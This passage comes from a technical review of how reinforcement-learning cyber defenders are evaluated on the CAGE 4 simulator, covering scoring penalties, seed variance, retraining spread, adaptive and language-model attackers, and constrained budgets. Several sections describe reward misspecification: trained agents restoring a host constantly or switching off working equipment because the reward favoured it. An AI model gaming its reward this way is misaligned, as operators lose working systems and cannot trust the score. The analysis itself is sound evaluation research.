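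Other defenders may be incurring these penalties without their developers knowing. Rice and colleagues point to a language-model defender by Castro and colleagues, whose prompt left out the Sleep action to keep the defender active. In one episode, the stated reason for 101 of its 499 recorded actions was that a decoy was still in progress and it would analyse a machine anyway. The simulator drops orders given while another action is in progress, but these incurred no penalty because they were not Restores.

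### What the Restore charge does to the ranking

The published scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert include a one-point penalty for every Restore that ran, but no penalty for dropped orders. KEEP restores about twice as many machines as H-MARL Expert, so the Restore penalties account for 40.3 of the 50.89 points separating their scores. These penalties make up 41.4% of KEEP's total loss and 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's.

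The size of the charge was a choice by the simulator's developers, and a different choice would change the gap. If each Restore cost c points and both defenders behaved as they do now, the gap would be

10.6 + 40.3c

With no penalty, H-MARL Expert would lead by about 11 points, less than the 14.9-point difference between two tests of the same KEEP policy. With a two-point penalty, it would lead by 91. Developers would retrain their defenders for a new penalty, so these figures show only how much the current ranking depends on the penalty.

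Some penalty for using Restore is reasonable, and a comment in the code describes this one as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime. However, the team already loses points when users cannot work on a machine during a Restore, so the same downtime can count twice. The contest's published penalties do not include the Restore penalty, although Singh and colleagues mention it.

When a user reported in 2024 that the simulator did not track Restore charges consistently, the benchmark's maintainers replied that they would probably leave the code alone and update the documentation. Changing the code would have made it impossible to compare agents after the contest.

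### How much of a score is luck?

The contest's evaluation script sets the seed for the network, the attacker and the users, but not for a learned policy's random choices. Repeating the evaluation therefore gives a different score. Rice and colleagues ran the same two-episode command twice and got scores of −196.5 and −181.

To find out how much this matters, they tested KEEP four times on the same 100 environment seeds and changed only its random picks. The scores for one environment seed had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The standard deviation between environment seeds, after removing this effect, was only 21.03. Variances add up, so the calculation is

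- total variance: 59.39² + 21.03² ≈ 3,527 + 442 = 3,969
- share due to the policy's picks: 3,527 / 3,969 ≈ 88.9%
- standard error of a mean over 100 episodes: √(3,969 / 100) ≈ 6.3 points

The share is so large because one different early choice can change everything that follows, including what the attacker and users do. The five most variable episodes also contribute a lot, and without them the share falls to 72%.

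KEEP's standard error of 6.3 points is larger than the 4.65-point gap between the contest's top two entries, whose order was already in doubt. Even with the smaller spread that the organisers published for the winner, each defender would need more than 400 episodes to reduce the 95% margin of error to 4.65 points.

Standard significance tests can also mislead here. In one pair of evaluations of the same KEEP policy, one evaluation scored higher than the other in 66 of 100 episodes, a difference that would be significant under a simple sign test.

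Setting the policy's seed would take one line of code and make a score repeatable. The score could still be high because of a lucky seed, so researchers would also need to test with several seeds.

How the policy picks its actions affects the score even more. When KEEP always took its most probable action instead of picking at random, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22. Rice and colleagues do not explain the drop. Possibly, an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation can get stuck repeating an unhelpful action. Papers often report scores without stating how the policy chose its actions.

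KEEP's own copy of the evaluation script has another fault. With 12 parallel processes, it tests at most 12 distinct episodes and repeats them to reach 100. Rice and colleagues know of no published score that this fault affected.

### Training the same defender again

Running more test episodes gives a better estimate of how good one trained policy is, but it doesn't show whether repeating the training would produce an equally good policy.

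Rice and colleagues therefore trained KEEP from scratch with three different seeds. They first repaired parts of the released training code, which had left some random draws unseeded and used the same network layout throughout. Each run lasted 2,000 updates, after which, according to a comment in the code, performance stops improving. They chose the seeds before seeing how most of the runs were performing, and tested each final policy four times.

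| Defender | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Released KEEP | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| First retrained version | −316.72 | −339.08 to −294.35 |
| Second retrained version | −218.71 | −234.04 to −203.38 |
| Third retrained version | −189.97 | −192.39 to −187.56 |

The best version matched the released defender, while the worst lost about 125 points more. The 127-point range is much larger than the uncertainty from testing any one version.

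Part of this range may reflect how quickly each run learned, since the first and third versions were still improving when training stopped. The released code also plays 25 episodes per update but learns from only five of them, and Rice and colleagues kept that setting in these runs. When they used all 25 with the first seed, KEEP reached −254.45 after learning from the same total number of episodes, a gain of 62 points, but there was no clear difference with the second seed.

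KEEP's developers did not record how long they trained the released version or how they selected it, so nobody knows whether it was a typical result or the best of many attempts. In *Trident* (2026), which tests learned defenders against stronger attackers, Masukawa and colleagues retrained KEEP and got a score of −202.34. That is just inside the interval for the released version, so readers cannot tell from the score alone that it belongs to a different policy.

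### When is a Restore correct?

Some researchers also report recovery precision, the share of a defender's recoveries that were performed on compromised machines. This seems easier to interpret than a score that sums penalties, but it depends on how the researchers decide whether a machine was compromised.

Rice and colleagues measured the precision of KEEP's Restores in two ways. It was 45.6% when they counted a Restore as correct only if the attacker held the machine just before the Restore finished. It was 71.6% when they counted a Restore as correct if the agent had seen an alert for that machine since its last recovery. Many alerts come from ordinary users, so the second measure counts many Restores of clean machines as correct.

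Li and colleagues report a precision of 71% for ACDZero and 61% for their KEEP baseline, but do not say what they counted as correct. The 10-point difference between the defenders is smaller than the 26-point difference between the two ways of scoring KEEP. If they scored both defenders in the same way, the two figures can still be compared with each other, but not with anyone else's.

Small recording errors can make the measure useless. At first, Rice and colleagues recorded each machine's state after the Restore had finished, so every successful Restore seemed to have targeted a clean machine, and KEEP's precision came out below 1%.

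### What the published tables leave out

The audit covers the contest leaderboard and four tables from 2026 that compare new defenders or attackers with the two reference defenders. Three of the tables come from the papers on Trident, ACDZero and HC-MARL. The fourth comes from *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh et al., 2026), which compares automated attackers.

| Table | What it gives | What is missing or unclear |
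|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 leaderboard | Mean over 100 episodes | Seeds, spread, how policies chose actions, which trained versions |
| Trident | Attackers, scoring rule, spread across three runs | Which retrained version of KEEP it used |
| ACDZero | Mean and spread over 100 episodes, attacker | What counts as a correct recovery, number of Restores |
| HC-MARL | Mean and spread over ten test runs | Whether the score includes the Restore charge |
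| Comparison of attackers | Attackers, definition of success | Seeds, spread, which version of H-MARL |

The leaderboard is less rigorous than the one for the second CAGE contest, which gave a confidence interval and the seed, and used 1,000 episodes per condition.

Even when two tables both include a spread, the spreads may not measure the same thing. The ±1.42 beside KEEP in *Trident* is the variation between the means of three runs of 500 episodes each. The ±21.07 beside KEEP in the ACDZero table is supposed to be the variation between single episodes, but it is less than half of what Rice and colleagues measured in any of their own tests of KEEP. They have not asked Li and colleagues about the difference.

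HC-MARL's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Qu and colleagues report about 230 Restores per episode for their three-level system. At one point each, the Restore penalties alone would add up to more than the system's entire reported loss of 146.2 points. Either the reported score leaves out these penalties, or the system used far fewer Restores in the runs that produced it.

Rice and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score should state five things:

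- **The defender:** the exact trained weights and code version, and whether the weights are the released ones or come from retraining.
- **The sampling:** how the policy chose its actions, the seeds for the environment and the policy, the number of episodes, and what any ± refers to.
- **The scoring:** the rule and the scenario, and for a precision, what counts as correct.
- **The attacker:** which red agent the defender faced.
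- **The counts:** whether action counts include dropped orders, how many Restores the agents sent and completed, and whether the simulator charged for all of them.

Most of this fits in a paragraph and requires no new experiments. The checklist lets readers see that two tests are different, but it cannot make them equivalent.

### Similar problems in other security research

Hicks and colleagues list sound evaluation, including statistical significance, among the three core challenges of learned cyber defence. The wider literature has often fallen short of this. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They looked for 11 methodological pitfalls and found at least two in every paper and 5.8 on average.

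| Pitfall | Papers affected, out of 66 | Fully affected |
|---|---|---|
| No clear evidence that learning had levelled off | 47 | 28 |
| Missing settings for the learning method | 45 | 21 |
| Too little attention to variation between training runs | 44 | 38 |
| No remedy for information the agent cannot see | 40 | 20 |
| Incomplete description of the learning problem | 39 | 4 |
| No remedy for changing attackers or networks | 36 | 23 |
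| Gains that may not come from the learned policy | 33 | 15 |
| Weak case for using reinforcement learning at all | 29 | 8 |
| Oversimplified environment | 27 | 12 |
| Errors in how the learning problem represents the task | 23 | 17 |
| Assumptions that would not hold in practice | 19 | 10 |

Two reviewers assessed each paper and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous. The figures do not apply directly to defender teams, because the survey left out multi-agent research and only seven of its papers were on autonomous cyber defence. But several of the pitfalls match what the audit found on CAGE 4. The description of the learning problem is incomplete because it does not list the Restore penalty, and some of HC-MARL's gains come from its handwritten filter rather than from learning.

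McFadden and colleagues also show that a small detail of a simulator can affect a defender's score. They trained single agents on a fast copy of the network from the second CAGE contest, with the defender always moving before the attacker. The agents averaged −17.2 in tests with the same order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A real network has no fixed order of moves, so the first score depends on a pattern that the agents could not rely on in practice.

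They recommend at least five training runs for each method and encourage 20 or more. Five may be too few, because the scores of the three retrained versions of KEEP have a standard deviation of about 67 points. If another method varied as much, it would take about 18 runs of each to bring the margin of error down to 44 points, ACDZero's lead over KEEP. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the number of runs needed could be much lower or higher.

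### Which rankings hold up?

Large score differences on CAGE 4 are reliable. The reliability of smaller differences depends on whether we are comparing two particular trained defenders or the methods that produced them.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Does the order hold? |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP above doing nothing | About 6,400 | Yes |
| KEEP above PPO with a fixed list | 404 | Probably, if both policies chose actions in the same way |
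| H-MARL Expert above KEEP | 51–60 | Yes for the released versions, mostly because of fewer Restores |
| ACDZero above KEEP | 44 | Probably for the versions tested, but unproven for the methods |
| Contest winner above H-MARL Expert | 16–18 | Probably, but nobody can rerun the winner |
| Contest winner above runner-up | 5 | Unresolved |
| H-MARL Expert above two-level HC-MARL | 2 | Unresolved |

Rice and colleagues did not retrain H-MARL Expert, so its lead over KEEP doesn't prove that a hierarchy is the better method. A retrained H-MARL Expert might score better than the released version or much worse.

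The audit covers one benchmark and two learned defenders. Dropped orders cannot be a problem in the second CAGE contest, because every action there takes one step. Nobody has checked whether Cyberwheel, another open simulator of similar size, also drops orders. Rice and colleagues did not test an agent that relies only on the observation described in the contest's documentation, though the missing busy flag should harm such an agent most.

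Rankings can also change from one simulator to another. When Shaikh and colleagues compared attackers built on reinforcement learning with attackers built on language models, which kind did better depended on whether they used CAGE 4 or Cyberwheel. The same may be true of defenders. Even within CAGE 4, all three tables that rank defenders use only the standard scripted attacker. Against a harsher attacker that Rice and colleagues wrote, KEEP and H-MARL Expert each lost about six times as many points as they did against the standard one.

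## What happens when the attacker adapts?

A defender that trains against one scripted attacker can learn that attacker's habits instead of a sound defence. Suppose an attacker picks one of two zones at each step, and the defender can watch only one. The defender stops the attack if it is watching the right zone. Otherwise it loses 10 points for an attack on Zone A or 5 for one on Zone B. The scripted attacker chooses Zone A 90% of the time, while an adaptive attacker learns the defender's policy and picks the zone where an attack will do more damage.

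| Defender | Average score against the script | Against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Always watches Zone A | −0.5 | −5 |
| Always watches Zone B | −9 | −10 |
| Watches Zone A two thirds of the time, at random | −3.3 | −3.3 |

Training against the script produces the policy in the first row, which loses ten times as much once the attacker switches to Zone B. The policy in the last row loses at most 3.3 points on average, whatever the attacker does, but a leaderboard that uses only the script would rank it well below the first policy.

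The standard CAGE 4 attacker chooses machines at random, so it often goes many steps without acting on a machine it already controls. A late Restore then loses few points, and a defender trained only against this attacker gains little extra reward by restoring sooner.

### Training a language model to attack

In *Trident*, published in August 2026, Masukawa and colleagues trained a language model to write attack plans in two simulators, CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel. The model is small by current standards, with seven billion parameters. One frozen model summarises the logs of earlier episodes, the trained model writes a plan, and another frozen model turns the plan into code that runs for a whole episode. Training compares eight plans at a time and makes the model more likely to write those with above-average rewards.

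The code replaces only parts of the simulator's scripted attacker, which still carries out the individual actions. Each defender faced an attacker that had adapted by training specifically against it before the test. The defenders' policies stayed fixed throughout, so they could not adapt in response. Few real intruders could practise on a copy of their target's defender, although anyone can download KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

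The table also includes a simpler attacker, which learned with PPO over four million steps against each defender.

| Defender | Standard attacker | PPO attacker | Trained language model | Loss from the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| Independent PPO team | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
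| Cyberwheel's PPO defender | 4,575 | −66 | 36 | 99% |

The average for the four CAGE 4 defenders is 628%. They rank in the same order against the standard attacker and the language model, so testing against the standard attacker gave the correct ranking but didn't show how much each team could lose.

Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, also attacked H-MARL Expert, using a language model to set goals and a PPO agent to pick the actions. Language models alone could not sustain an attack over several stages. The models tested had at most 70 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

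In contrast, even an untrained language model lowered H-MARL Expert's average score to −598 in the *Trident* experiments, probably because the underlying script handled the details. That average excludes the runs in which the model's code failed.

### What a loss of 628% means

On CAGE 4, the percentage is the extra points lost divided by the points the team lost to the standard attacker. For KEEP, that is (2,084 − 202) / 202, or about 930%, which means KEEP lost roughly ten times as many points as it did to the standard attacker. The figure can exceed 100% because a score that starts below zero can keep falling.

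The percentage also depends on how good the defender was to begin with. The weaker version of H-MARL lost about 1,300 extra points and H-MARL Expert only about 720, yet the weaker version has the smaller percentage because it started from −941. Adding up the four teams' losses before calculating the percentage gives an increase of 376% instead of 628%.

Cyberwheel's defender starts with a positive score, so a 100% loss would take it to zero, and its 99% loss is not comparable with the 628%. The defender also earns points when the attacker falls for a decoy. An attacker that never touched a decoy would lower the defender's score without doing any damage, so the drop may overstate the harm to real servers. The simpler PPO attacker pushed this defender's score slightly lower than the language model did.

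### A harsher attacker without any learning

The hand-written attacker from the audit by Rice and colleagues lowered KEEP's score from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. Its result against H-MARL Expert was almost the same as the trained language model's. It did about half as much damage to KEEP as the language model did, though the two studies used different trained copies of KEEP.

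Rice and colleagues made two changes to the standard script. Their attacker gains full control of machines faster and then spends less time exploring. It also prefers to return to machines it already fully controls, which gives it more time for Impact and Degrade, its only actions that affect the score directly.

Against an attacker with only the first change, KEEP scored −317. The first change therefore accounts for 129 of the 928 extra points KEEP lost against the full version, or 14%. The other 86% came from adding the attacker's preference for machines it already controlled. The split is approximate, because returning to such machines does more damage when the attacker gains control quickly. The first change also made Impact and Degrade more frequent, so the 14% is not purely from faster break-ins.

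The number of compromised machines supports the same conclusion. In tests of KEEP with a supervisory rule, intruders held an average of 20.8% of the protected machines per step against the standard attacker and 20.1% against the harsher one. The harsher attacker did more damage with each machine it held without holding more machines.

This is still a weakness in the defence, because a real saboteur would also keep disrupting the machines under their control. Much of the loss was avoidable in principle. KEEP's score against the harsher attacker rose to −328 when Rice and colleagues added a rule that used perfect information about intruders to order a Restore whenever the responsible agent was free. No real defender has that information, but the result shows how much the score depends on removing intruders quickly.

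There is no such breakdown for the language model's attacks. The model was rewarded for stopping services and taking full control of machines, among other steps, so its training also favoured actions that the score penalises. That reward tracked the CAGE 4 defenders' losses closely, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.94.

### How close is this to having no defence?

Rice and colleagues report a score of −6,593 for doing nothing. They do not name the attacker beside that figure, but it was almost certainly the standard attacker, because the score is close to the do-nothing scores from Silva and from Dudman and Bull.

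KEEP lost about 3% as many points to the standard attacker as a team that did nothing. Its losses to the hand-written attacker and the language model were 17% and 32% of that same do-nothing score. A team that did nothing would probably lose at least as much to a harsher attacker. If so, KEEP still prevented most of the possible damage in all three cases. A proper comparison would need a separate do-nothing score for each attacker.

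### Does training against other attackers help?

The most direct remedy is to train against several attackers, but they have to expose different weaknesses. Rice and colleagues tested KEEP, without retraining it, against eight other scripted attackers from the *Trident* collection. Its scores ranged from −99 to −206. It did better against seven of the eight than against the standard script, so it is not narrowly fitted to that script. However, six of the eight concentrate on one part of the network, which may make them easier for any defender to handle.

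Training against a harsher attacker has helped only a little so far. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against their own attacker in three runs. The average gains were 26, 72 and 109 points, while the attacker had added 928 points to KEEP's losses. In three more runs, they used a milder version of the attacker, which returned less often to machines it controlled. One run gained 70 points and the others lost 52 and 124.

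The runs tested each policy against the attacker it had just trained against, which should be the easiest case. They kept KEEP's original learning rates, so a different training setup might do better. They also do not show whether any gain would carry over to an attacker the policy had not trained against.

Singh and colleagues say that H-MARL can adapt to changed attacker strategies with minimal fine-tuning (a short period of further training). This would make a defender quicker to update once its owners can simulate the new attacker, but it would not protect the network the first time that attacker appeared.

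### Training attacker and defender together

Hicks and colleagues suggest letting the attacker learn alongside the defender, so that the defender keeps meeting new behaviour. In an early example, Kunz and colleagues extended Microsoft's CyberBattleSim simulator in 2022 to train both sides. Their trained defenders adapted and significantly reduced the attacker's progress, according to *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026).

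Joint training can cycle without either side settling on a good strategy. In the two-zone example, if the defender always watches Zone A, the attacker learns to choose Zone B. The defender then learns to watch Zone B, and the attacker returns to Zone A.

One solution is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. If the defender watches Zone A with probability p, an attack there does 10(1 − p) points of damage on average, and an attack on Zone B does 5p. These are equal when p is two thirds, the policy in the last row of the table, so the attacker has no better target. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns such an equilibrium directly and reports that it works in a complex cyber defence simulation.

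An equilibrium protects only against the moves that the simulator contains. If a third zone existed but training had left it out, the defender would never watch it. Exact equilibria are also hard to find in large networks, so a learned attacker may miss the defender's worst weakness. The PPO attacker in the *Trident* experiments did less damage to one H-MARL team than the standard script did.

To test whether joint training protects against unfamiliar attackers, researchers would have to keep some attackers out of training. They could then use those attackers to compare the jointly trained team with one trained only against the script. The test would also need to include an attacker that trains against the finished defender, because a fixed set of unfamiliar scripts might miss the defender's weak points.

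### False and manipulated alerts

None of these attackers tampered with the defenders' observations. In CAGE 4, ordinary users trigger false alerts at random, but an attacker could trigger them deliberately when an unnecessary Restore would be most disruptive, or suppress the alerts that would reveal an intrusion.

*Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (2021), an early study of intrusion detectors, trained both the attacker and the detector on this problem. The attacker learned to alter measurable features of its traffic, while the detector kept learning from stored examples of altered traffic that had evaded it. The attacker soon fooled the detector reliably, and the detector's performance fell slightly. The detector only classified traffic and did not choose a response, so the study does not show how a false alert would affect a team like KEEP.

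Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address responses to misleading data. Despite the title, their "Red-Team" agent does not play the intruder. It is a cautious critic inside the defence:

1. The system uses past data to work out which evidence must come before each response, and it excludes responses that skip those steps.
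2. One policy proposes a response and earns rewards for stopping threats.
3. The critic evaluates the same options and earns rewards for opposing disruptive responses without enough evidence.
4. If the two policies disagree too much, or the system's score for the quality of its explanation is too low, a person decides.

The system's results on CICIoT2023 do not show how it would do against an adaptive attacker, because this public dataset contains recorded traffic from connected devices, and recorded attacks cannot react to a defender. On this dataset, the system caught 96.1% of attacks and had a false-positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three existing detectors.

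Under Zhang and colleagues' definition of manipulation, the attacker can alter or delay only some of the data channels, within fixed limits, and can corrupt a limited share of the historical data. During training, the researchers monitored false positives on manipulated validation data. They prove that manipulation can change the rate of disruptive false positives by no more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference manipulation makes to the probability of any event in the data. If that distance were 0.05, a rate of 1.8% could rise to at most 6.8%.

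The bound applies to any fixed decision rule, with or without a critic, so it isn't evidence that the critic helps. A separate proof shows that adding a check before disruptive actions can never increase false positives, because the check can only block actions. But it may also block necessary ones, so an attacker who kept the evidence ambiguous might gain time while the system waited for a person to decide.

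## Do trained agents defend in ways an operator would accept?

A defender can score well and still disrupt the network more than its owner would tolerate. Training improves only what the reward measures, so a small mistake in the reward can produce a useless defender. In the five-step example with one host, the penalty for each Restore was one point, and a single Restore just after the attack scored better than restoring all the time. With a penalty of 0.2 points, restoring all the time scores better.

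| Defender's behaviour | Score at 1 point per Restore | Score at 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| One Restore, in step 3 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| Restore at every step | −5 | −1 |

An agent trained with the lower Restore penalty would learn to keep the host permanently offline by constantly restoring it. The learning method would have worked correctly, but the unwanted behaviour earns a higher reward, a problem called reward misspecification. With a penalty of c per Restore, a single Restore scores −1.6 − c and constant restoring scores −5c, so constant restoring scores better whenever c is below 0.4. In a real network, nobody can calculate this threshold in advance.

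The same thing happened in Cheah and colleagues' truck convoy, where agents switched off working equipment because the reward did not penalise it.

### Detailed rewards and simple ones

Most simulators use dense rewards, which combine many penalties and give feedback at almost every step. The reward from the second CAGE contest is typical, and *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* gives its formula. At each step the defender loses 0.1 points for a compromised user machine, 1 for a compromised server, 1 for using Restore and 10 if the attacker carries out Impact. One Restore therefore loses as many points as ten steps with an intruder on a user machine, a trade-off that would suit only some organisations.

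A sparse reward gives feedback only when the network reaches a particular state, such as having no compromised machines. The designer has fewer reward values to set, but the agent may have to search for a long time before it receives any reward. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared the two kinds of reward with a single defender in two simulators. One was Yawning Titan, with 2 to 50 machines in a line and an attacker that strikes on 90% of steps and never fails. The other was MiniCAGE, a fast copy of the network from the second CAGE contest. They trained each defender 25 times and tested every final policy on 1,000 episodes.

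Scores from different rewards are not comparable, so Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines. They counted in the middle and at the end of each step and used the higher number. If an attacker holds three machines and the defender then cleans one, the count for that step is three, whereas most simulators would record only the two that remain.

The table gives the average count per step and the average in the worst 5% of cases. Lower numbers are better. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over all network sizes and orders of moves.

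| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | Worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 if the network is clean | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: −1 if the attacker reaches its goal | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse: both of these | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense: −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Dense: the same kind of penalty, plus prices for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

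In MiniCAGE, the network still counts as "clean" when the attacker holds only its starting position among the user machines. The attacker aims to compromise every machine in Yawning Titan and to disrupt the operational server in MiniCAGE.

In Yawning Titan, agents rewarded for a clean network did better than those given dense rewards. On 50 machines with the attacker moving first, all 25 training runs with each of the two clean-network rewards found the best possible policy, and none of the runs with dense rewards did. When the order of moves was random, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, agents did much worse with every reward. Those trained with the best reward left an average of 18 of the 50 machines compromised, compared with 31 or 32 for those trained with dense rewards.

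The MiniCAGE results are less favourable to sparse rewards than the paper's summary, which reports that they lower risk. The average improved only from 1.41 to 1.29, while the worst 5% of cases worsened from 2.02 to 3.11. Results also varied more between training runs.

The choice of reward also changed the agents' behaviour in MiniCAGE. With the sparse reward for a clean network, the attacker gained full control of a machine in the operational subnet 0.33 times per episode, compared with 8.12 times under the standard reward. However, the attacker disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. Bates and colleagues consider the sparse policy better aligned with security goals because it mostly confines the attacker to user machines. An operator whose business depends on the operational server might prefer the policy trained with the standard reward.

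The sparse agents also used Restore less often, although the reward did not penalise it. This may be because an agent has one action per step, so a needless Restore takes a turn it could use for something else. The one-host example has no such competition for turns. If its defender earned +1 for each step that ended with a clean host, restoring at every step would score 5 and the single Restore only 4. Sparse rewards therefore do not always prevent excessive restoring.

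These rewards also work only if agents reach the rewarded state often. Bates and colleagues point out that their episodes start with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent earns a reward immediately. The reward that only punished the attacker's success did badly, partly because a defender sees fewer successful attacks as it improves. CAGE 4 might be a difficult case. Intruders held about a fifth of the machines that KEEP's agents protected, so a team would rarely see an entirely clean network after the early steps.

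### Setting a budget instead of a price

Operators may find it easier to state a limit than a price. An IT manager can decide that 50 machine resets in a shift is too many without knowing how many points a reset is worth. Constrained learning uses such limits directly. The agent maximises its score subject to a budget for each kind of disruption, and the training procedure finds the prices:

maximise J − Σ λₖ(Cₖ − Bₖ)

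J is the expected score, Cₖ is the average amount of disruption of kind k per episode, and Bₖ is its budget. The multiplier λₖ is the price of that disruption. After each batch of episodes, Silva updates it as follows:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + 0.01 × (Cₖ − Bₖ))

The price rises while the team is over budget and falls, though never below zero, while it is under.

In the one-host example, the budget could be one Restore per episode, with no fixed penalty for restoring. Suppose the agent can choose only between restoring at every step and restoring once in step 3. The multiplier, which is the penalty per Restore, starts at zero, so constant restoring scores 0 and the single Restore scores −1.6. The agent therefore restores five times, four over budget, and each update raises the multiplier by 0.04. After 11 updates the multiplier reaches 0.44, passing the threshold of 0.4 above which the single Restore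 scores better. The agent then switches to one Restore, which meets the budget, and the multiplier stops changing.

Silva applied this to CAGE 4 with three budgets per episode:

- 50 Restores, to limit downtime;
- 10 Restores ordered without any visible alert, to limit work for analysts;
- 20 firewall changes, counting both blocking and unblocking.

These are test values, which Silva says an organisation should replace with its own. A fixed limit of 50 is also much stricter on a large network. It allows about 1.8 Restores per machine when the defended zones hold 28 machines, but only about 0.45 when they hold 112.

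The second budget only roughly measures whether a Restore is justified. A Restore counts as supported if the agent can see an alert on any machine in its area, even if that isn't the machine being restored. But because alerts disappear after one step, a Restore in response to a slightly older alert can count as unsupported.

Silva's constrained teams also had a hard stop. Once a budget was used up, the software replaced further orders of that kind with Sleep.

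### Staying within budget and failing to defend

The constrained team used MAPPO with a graph representation, so the fairest comparison is with the same method trained without budgets. Each was trained three times for 200 episodes. Silva's full system adds several components, including information about the remaining budget, extra weight on the worst episodes and a check that estimates how an intrusion might spread.

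| Defender | Mean score | Restores ordered per episode | Episodes over the downtime budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,149 | 426 | 100% |
| Graph MAPPO | −3,979 | 355 | 100% |
| Graph MAPPO with budgets | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Full system | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

Budgets cut the share of episodes with violations from 100% to two in 600. The hard stop contributed, but it cannot be the only reason, because a team that relied on it would have used nearly 50 Restores in most episodes, and this team averaged 15.5. The full system averaged 48.2, so it probably reached the stop much more often.

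The constrained team lost about 3,000 more points than the unconstrained one and scored slightly worse than doing nothing, which also never exceeds the budget. Two longer runs of 300 episodes gave almost the same score, −6,962. Silva argues that the loss is acceptable because a team that breaks its budgets is not deployable, but a defender that protects the network no better than an idle one is not worth deploying either. The experiment shows that budgets can control how often agents use Restore, but not that a team can defend well within them.

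Silva also tested the teams on networks with unfamiliar numbers of machines. The constrained team stayed within the downtime budget in all 120 episodes but scored −7,286, compared with −3,517 for the unconstrained team.

In another test, an attacker trained with PPO for 20 updates against each finished team. At its lowest, the unconstrained team scored 1,147 points less than at the first update. The constrained team dropped by up to 476 points and the full system by up to 541. Silva interprets the smaller drops as a sign of robustness, but the score of a team that already performs like an idle one can't fall much further. If the unconstrained team started near its usual score, it was still well ahead of the constrained team after dropping. The full system ended 680 points above where it started, which suggests that the attacker hadn't learned much. Silva tested only one trained copy of each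 team.

### Low averages, few violations and guarantees

The multiplier responds only to the average number of Restores per episode. A team that used none in nine episodes and 400 in the tenth would average 40, which is under the limit of 50, so its multiplier would fall even though one episode used eight times the limit. Silva's full system had a milder form of this problem. It averaged fewer than 50 Restores but exceeded the limit in more than one episode in eight.

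A low violation rate is better evidence, but only for the conditions tested. Two violations in 600 episodes (0.3%) are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, if the episodes are independent. All 600 episodes came from three trained teams facing the standard attacker, and the 0.3% covers only the downtime budget. In a separate test of the full system with an added predictor of future overruns, the system exceeded the downtime budget in 5% of episodes, the budget for unsupported Restores in 8% and the firewall budget in 31%.

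A guarantee would have to hold against every attacker and on every network. Silva does not claim one, because the mathematical results behind the multiplier method do not apply to neural networks that act on partial information. A fixed rule outside the policy could provide a guarantee. Silva's hard stop comes close, but it checks the remaining budget before the agents act. With one Restore left, all five agents could each order one in the same step, bringing the total to 54, four over budget. Checking the orders one at a time would prevent this.

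The stop apparently did not work for firewall changes in the test with the added predictor. The system averaged 105 of them per episode against a budget of 20, which the stop should have made impossible.

Even a reliable stop only caps the number of actions the agents take. A team that has used all its Restores before Phase 2B cannot clean Operational Zone B when attacks there do the most damage. An attacker could cause this by triggering false alerts early on. Silva would hand control to a person when a budget runs out, which makes the limit less dangerous but requires somebody to be available.

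### Do agents need budgets to show restraint?

Silva concludes that learning from reward alone produces teams that lack operational discipline. All the unconstrained learning methods in the study exceeded the downtime budget in every episode, averaging 311 to 430 Restores.

The audit by Rice and colleagues contradicts this as a general claim. H-MARL Expert, which trained without a budget, averages 37.2 Restores per episode, which is within Silva's limit. It scores −136, thousands of points better than any team in Silva's study. KEEP averages 77.5 Restores and would exceed the limit, but by much less than Silva's teams.

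Learning alone does not explain H-MARL Expert's restraint, because its handwritten top-level rule allows recovery only after a sign of compromise and the simulator deducts a point for each Restore. Its average also does not show how many individual episodes went over 50, or whether the agent would meet the other two budgets.

Silva's teams had trained for only 200 episodes, so they may not have had time to learn restraint. Their Restore counts are probably also too high, because they include every Restore the agents selected, including any that the simulator dropped because the agent was busy. About a fifth of an agent's possible actions are Restores, so five agents choosing at random on each of 500 steps would select nearly 500 Restores. An average action takes about 2.6 steps, so if the agents waited for each action to finish, they would select about 190. Silva's random team averaged 426,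 which suggests that its agents kept selecting actions while they were busy.

Whether a team stays within a Restore budget can depend on whether the budget counts ordered or completed Restores. Without its check for busy agents, H-MARL Expert ordered about 183 Restores per episode but carried out exactly the same actions as it did with the check. This version would fail a budget based on orders, even though both versions completed the same number of Restores. An operator concerned about downtime should count completed Restores.

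An agent that stays within a limit can still choose poor individual responses. Fewer than half of KEEP's Restore actions targeted a compromised machine, and KEEP took about 42 clean machines offline per episode. Rigoni and colleagues found the opposite fault in their policies, which often kept analysing machines that the attacker already controlled.

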